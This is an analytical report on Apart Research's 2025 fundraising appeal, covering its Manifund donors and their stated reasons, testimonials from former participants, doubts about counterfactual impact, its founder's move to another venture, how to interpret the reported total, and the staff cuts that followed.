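Unlike the foundations, many of the people who gave to Apart's 2025 appeal explained their reasons in public, mostly in comments on Manifund. Eight of the first ten people to pledge there left a comment, and six of those described what Apart had done for them. Eevee noted in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* that regrantors often put $1,000 to $2,000 into a Manifund campaign, which would not have changed much for an organisation spending about $80,000 a month.

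### One grant of $100,000

In June, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave $100,000 from a regranting budget. This was ten times the minimum that Manifund required, so the smaller pledges no longer depended on one another. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, regrantors made 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, and only four, including Ngo's, were for $100,000 or more. Ngo made two other grants in that period, of $15,000 and $5,000, so five-sixths of the money he granted went to Apart.

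He explained the grant in one sentence, writing that "building a culture of hands-on experimentation" was probably the best way to do AI safety outreach and that Apart seemed to have done it very well. This reasoning supports the sprints and their effect on how newcomers work. It doesn't depend on Apart's papers or job placements, which took up most of the appeal. It is also a reply to the worry that hackathons bring diminishing returns on novelty, because newcomers can learn by experimenting even if their results aren't new.

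Ryan Kidd gave $10,000 in two payments of $5,000. He runs MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with established mentors, and Apart lists MATS among the programmes that have accepted Apart's participants. His donation record also includes $5,000 for Apart's December 2023 proposal, more than a quarter of what that proposal raised on Manifund. Manifund shows no stated reason for his 2025 gifts or for the $50 from Nuño Sempere, another regrantor.

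Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research consultancy Arb, gave the fullest assessment. He compared Apart with other groups that bring people into the field, such as BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, and AI Safety Camp. Three of the four groups he named also struggled to get money from institutions, he wrote, and two also tried to produce real research. Apart met his criteria for technically knowledgeable leaders, friendliness, good habits of reasoning, the number of people it handled, and practical work, such as sending ideas to conferences to get reviewers' feedback. The only criterion he marked "mixed?" was whether people in machine learning, AI safety and governance took Apart seriously. His doubt fits Apart's admission that it had neglected the wider AI safety community.

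Leech offered $4,500, which Manifund's table appears to round up to $5,000. He still had $85,000 to give away after the offer. In August he gave about $97,000 to a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI. He liked Apart but evidently didn't think it was the best use of most of his budget.

He also wondered whether showing the full target of about $1 million discouraged donors by making their gifts look small, though he thought it had "the advantage of being fully honest". A $50 gift was 0.5% of the minimum Manifund required and 0.005% of the goal. The early pledges are consistent with his worry, but they would look much the same if only former participants with little money to spare had noticed the appeal.

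Apart turned to the public after two institutions disappointed it, but most of the money it raised on Manifund came from the four regrantors, whose role was to make grants. Together they gave about $115,000 of the $135,000 that Manifund records for the appeal, and everyone else on the site gave about $20,000. Ngo alone gave roughly three-quarters of the Manifund total, which would have covered less than six weeks of Apart's planned spending.

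### What former participants said

At least ten of the first 13 people to comment on Manifund said they had benefited from Apart themselves. Several said it let them in when other programmes would not have. Abby Lupi, an early-career researcher without a graduate degree, had thought contributing to research was out of reach. Felix Michalak complained that AI safety was elitist and offered students almost no way in, and said Apart was the only organisation he knew that worked against this. Markela Zeneli called it the most accessible research group she had encountered.

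Lucie Philippon commented that her hackathon reports were her first publications, and Jeremias Ferrao said that his time in the Lab led to his first paper at a workshop of a major conference. Mindy Ng described coming from industry and going through all three stages, from sprint to fellowship. Another participant told Apart Research that they had stayed passive for a long time until a hackathon prompted them to start a project, which Apart later supported through the Studio.

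These accounts are good evidence that Apart did what it said it did. The commenters describe going through the same three stages, and they had nothing obvious to gain from praising Apart, although some may have wanted to keep using the programme. Their stories also support Apart's claim that it reached people whom selection by CV would have missed. But people who found their weekend dull and never came back had little reason to comment on a fundraising page. Apart had more than 3,500 participants by then, so neither the 13 comments nor the 36 testimonials on its own website can show what usually happened to participants.

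They also cannot show what these people would have done without Apart. Someone who gives up a weekend to write a research report is already keen, and Apart then picks the best teams for further help, so many of them might have found another way into the field. Apart could have tested this by comparing teams that barely got into the Studio with teams that barely missed it, since the two groups would have been about equally able at the start.

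Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who runs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, had organised hackathons in Paris before and after adopting Apart's format, and found the format far more effective for the effort it took. He wrote that, on average, 0.6 of a person started working full-time on AI safety after each Apart hackathon in Paris. He pledged $10 of the $17 in his Manifund account.

His estimate is the strongest evidence in the comments, because he had seen other formats and counted results over several events. It is also surprisingly high. Apart's own count of 26 placements from 42 sprints is also about 0.6 per sprint, but it covers every site, and Apart said it had used more than 50 locations. If Paris alone matched the worldwide rate, either the other sites produced almost nobody or Apart failed to count most of the people they produced.

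Apart has given some support to the second explanation. JaimeRV (2025) wrote in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* that Apart had tracked little data on participants at local sites, and that organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had reported several career changes. Paris may also have been unusual. Segerie was head of the AI safety unit at EffiSciences, a French organisation that was already recruiting students, so some of his participants had probably begun moving into the field before the hackathon. Their careers were not necessarily a result of the events, though Segerie believed that the events had made them possible.

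### The reviewer's doubts in 2023

A reviewer of Apart's December 2023 proposal had already asked whether successful participants would have done as well without Apart. The reviewer gave the example of someone who attends a hackathon and later gets a research post at Oxford, and asked how a donor would know that they wouldn't have found something just as impressive anyway. The reviewer was positive overall, but called this perhaps the biggest doubt.

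Apart Research replied that a peer-reviewed paper, preferably as first author, is nearly essential for most research careers, and that its fellows were unlikely to produce one so quickly without help. To support the first claim, it reported that some fellows had spent most of their job interviews talking about their Apart project. For the second, it had only the fellows' own opinions, and it conceded that better evidence was "harder to come by".

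The argument is reasonable for fellows who became first authors, but there cannot have been many. If each of Apart's 22 papers had one first author, first authors would make up about a fifth of its 105 fellows. The share could be somewhat higher, because machine learning papers often name joint first authors. For the other fellows, Apart would need to show that being a later author, or working on a project that never became a paper, also made a difference.

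Apart has since published stronger testimonials, though of the same kind. JaimeRV quotes Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at the AI company Anthropic, as estimating that the fellowship gave him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress". Marks did at least consider what would have happened without the fellowship, and his claim is more modest than the usual success story, since he thought he would have got there anyway, but later. If that is typical, Apart mainly saves capable people time, which would still be worth a lot to anyone who thinks the next few years matter most for AI safety.

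The reviewer also worried that the application might be exaggerating. Apart said all its numbers were correct and offered more evidence on request. The reviewer thought it might be more efficient to fund promising individuals directly. Apart answered that it met so many people through its sprints that it could find talent no funder would have noticed. This is probably its best reply, and the participants' comments support it, since several came from people with no degree or contacts in the field.

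The reviewer also didn't understand why nobody else had funded the work yet. Apart said its team had been too small for much of 2023 to raise money seriously. That was a fair answer at the time, but by 2025 Apart had asked the main funders and received large grants from some of them. It then needed a different explanation, and said LTFF was running short of money.

### Kran and Seldon

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, raised a question about Apart's leadership. Apart's founder, Esben Kran, had started Seldon, an accelerator for AI security companies, and was building it while Apart was asking for money to keep its team together. In a newsletter, Manifund lists Seldon's first batch of four start-ups as one of five residencies it had supported over a year.

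In its reply to Chen, Apart Research called Seldon a "for-profit sister organization" with a separate purpose. It said Apart would continue its public-good research and mid-career training, while Seldon would help security technology grow quickly. Kran would work with the board, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and the engineer Jaime Raldúa to find his successor as chief executive. Apart also described a reorganisation, with more frequent sprints, quarterly research workshops and changes to its academic work, and promised supporters a newsletter about how it used their money.

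The reply addressed the difference in purpose but not Kran's time. An interim chief executive who is also launching a company has less attention for a charity in a financial crisis. Donors who read only the appeal would not have known to ask about this, because even a later version of Apart Research's Manifund page listed Kran as an adviser and named no chief executive. The two organisations could also compete for the same people, since a talented sprint participant might join the Lab or found a start-up. But Kran's departure had a practical advantage for donors, because Apart had to show that it could work without its founder.

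Apart thanked Chen for his support, though Manifund's list of regrants includes none from him to this appeal. He may have given his own money or helped in some other way.

### What the $619,921 included

On 17 June, Apart said it had met four milestones and had funding into 2026. When the main appeal ended on 13 July, Apart's donation page showed a total of $619,921. That was 65% of the goal and enough for 7.8 months of the planned budget.

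The two statements are hard to reconcile with the four milestones on Manifund. The last was the full $954,800, and the final total passed only the first three. The early and later versions of the Manifund page give the same four amounts, so Apart did not lower them there. It may have used different milestones on its own website, or counted money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

The claim about 2026 is easier to accept, because $619,921 would have lasted from the start of July until late February at the planned rate of spending. But the whole sum may not have been new money. One version of the donation page labelled it total funding for 2025, and Apart told readers on its Manifund page to check the website for a total that included other sources.

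If the total covers all of 2025, it should include Open Philanthropy's January grant of $161,280. The appeal would then have raised at most $458,641, and less if Apart received any other grants in the first months of the year.

| What the $619,921 covers | New money from the appeal | Manifund milestones passed | Time at the planned budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appeal only | $619,921 | Three | 7.8 months |
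| All of 2025, including the January grant | At most $458,641 | Two | At most 5.8 months |

On the second reading, the appeal would not have paid for the full team even until the end of the year, and Apart would have had to cut costs or find more money to keep operating into 2026. The label makes this reading plausible, but Apart may have reused the campaign total under an imprecise heading.

About $485,000 of the total did not come through Manifund, and who gave it is the largest unknown in the campaign. Small gifts cannot explain much of it. Raising that sum at the average of the first ten pledges would have taken about 14,000 people, four times as many as had ever attended an Apart event. Even gifts of $5,000 would have required 97 donors. A few wealthy donors or institutions must therefore have given most of it, unless a large part was older grant money. Without the January grant, about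 $324,000 remains, more than twice what came through Manifund.

The deadline also seems to have moved. On 28 May, Eevee wrote that Apart had 21 days left, which implies a deadline of 18 June. Manifund's page gave 30 June as the closing date, and the main appeal continued for two weeks after that. Apart announced that it was safe one day before the earliest of these dates, so in the last weeks of the campaign it was raising money to extend its runway rather than to survive.

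### Half the staff by November

The donations kept Apart running, but by 23 November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, according to JaimeRV, rather than the eight its May appeal had sought to fund. At the average cost per post in the May budget, having four fewer staff would save $345,600 a year and reduce the annual budget to $609,200. The $619,921 would then last just over a year instead of less than eight months. Apart may have chosen to have a smaller team, or people may have left while unsure whether they would be paid.

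The smaller team still ran large events. The weekend JaimeRV's post appeared, Apart and BlueDot Impact were holding what Apart called the biggest AI safety hackathon so far, with more than 1,000 participants, 15 local groups and over $20,000 in prizes from sponsors. This event accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in Apart's total participants since May. JaimeRV said that Apart could take two or three times as many people at a hackathon for little extra money.

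The later stages depend more on staff, and the cuts seem to have hurt them. Apart had put 40 people through the Studio between December 2024 and the spring appeal, but the total in November was only 45. One paper got into the main NeurIPS conference, and JaimeRV wrote that there would have been a second "but for capacity issues". The counts of 105 fellows and 22 papers had not changed since May, but they are probably out of date, because the same post mentions newly accepted papers and a project that had just entered the fellowship.

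In the November post, Apart asked for money to grow and did not warn of closure. It listed what donors could fund, from one person in the Studio for about $1,000 to three new staff positions. The three positions would have cost $270,000 in total and brought the staff back to about seven.

Apart had apparently learned from its spring campaign. It set no overall target this time, so individual gifts would not look small next to a million-dollar goal. One of the new positions was for a communications specialist, which addressed Apart's complaint that funders misunderstood its work. The appeal also gave a section to personal stories, which Apart thought it had neglected in grant applications. JaimeRV called Kran "our previous CEO", so Kran had left the interim role by then, but the post did not name his successor.

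Apart has also become a registered charity in its own right. Its page on the donation site Every.org lists it as a US non-profit with its own tax number. The change probably came after May 2025, when Apart was still budgeting for a fiscal sponsor. Apart can now receive tax-deductible gifts directly and may save part of Ashgro's fee, but it has to pay for its own accounting and legal work.
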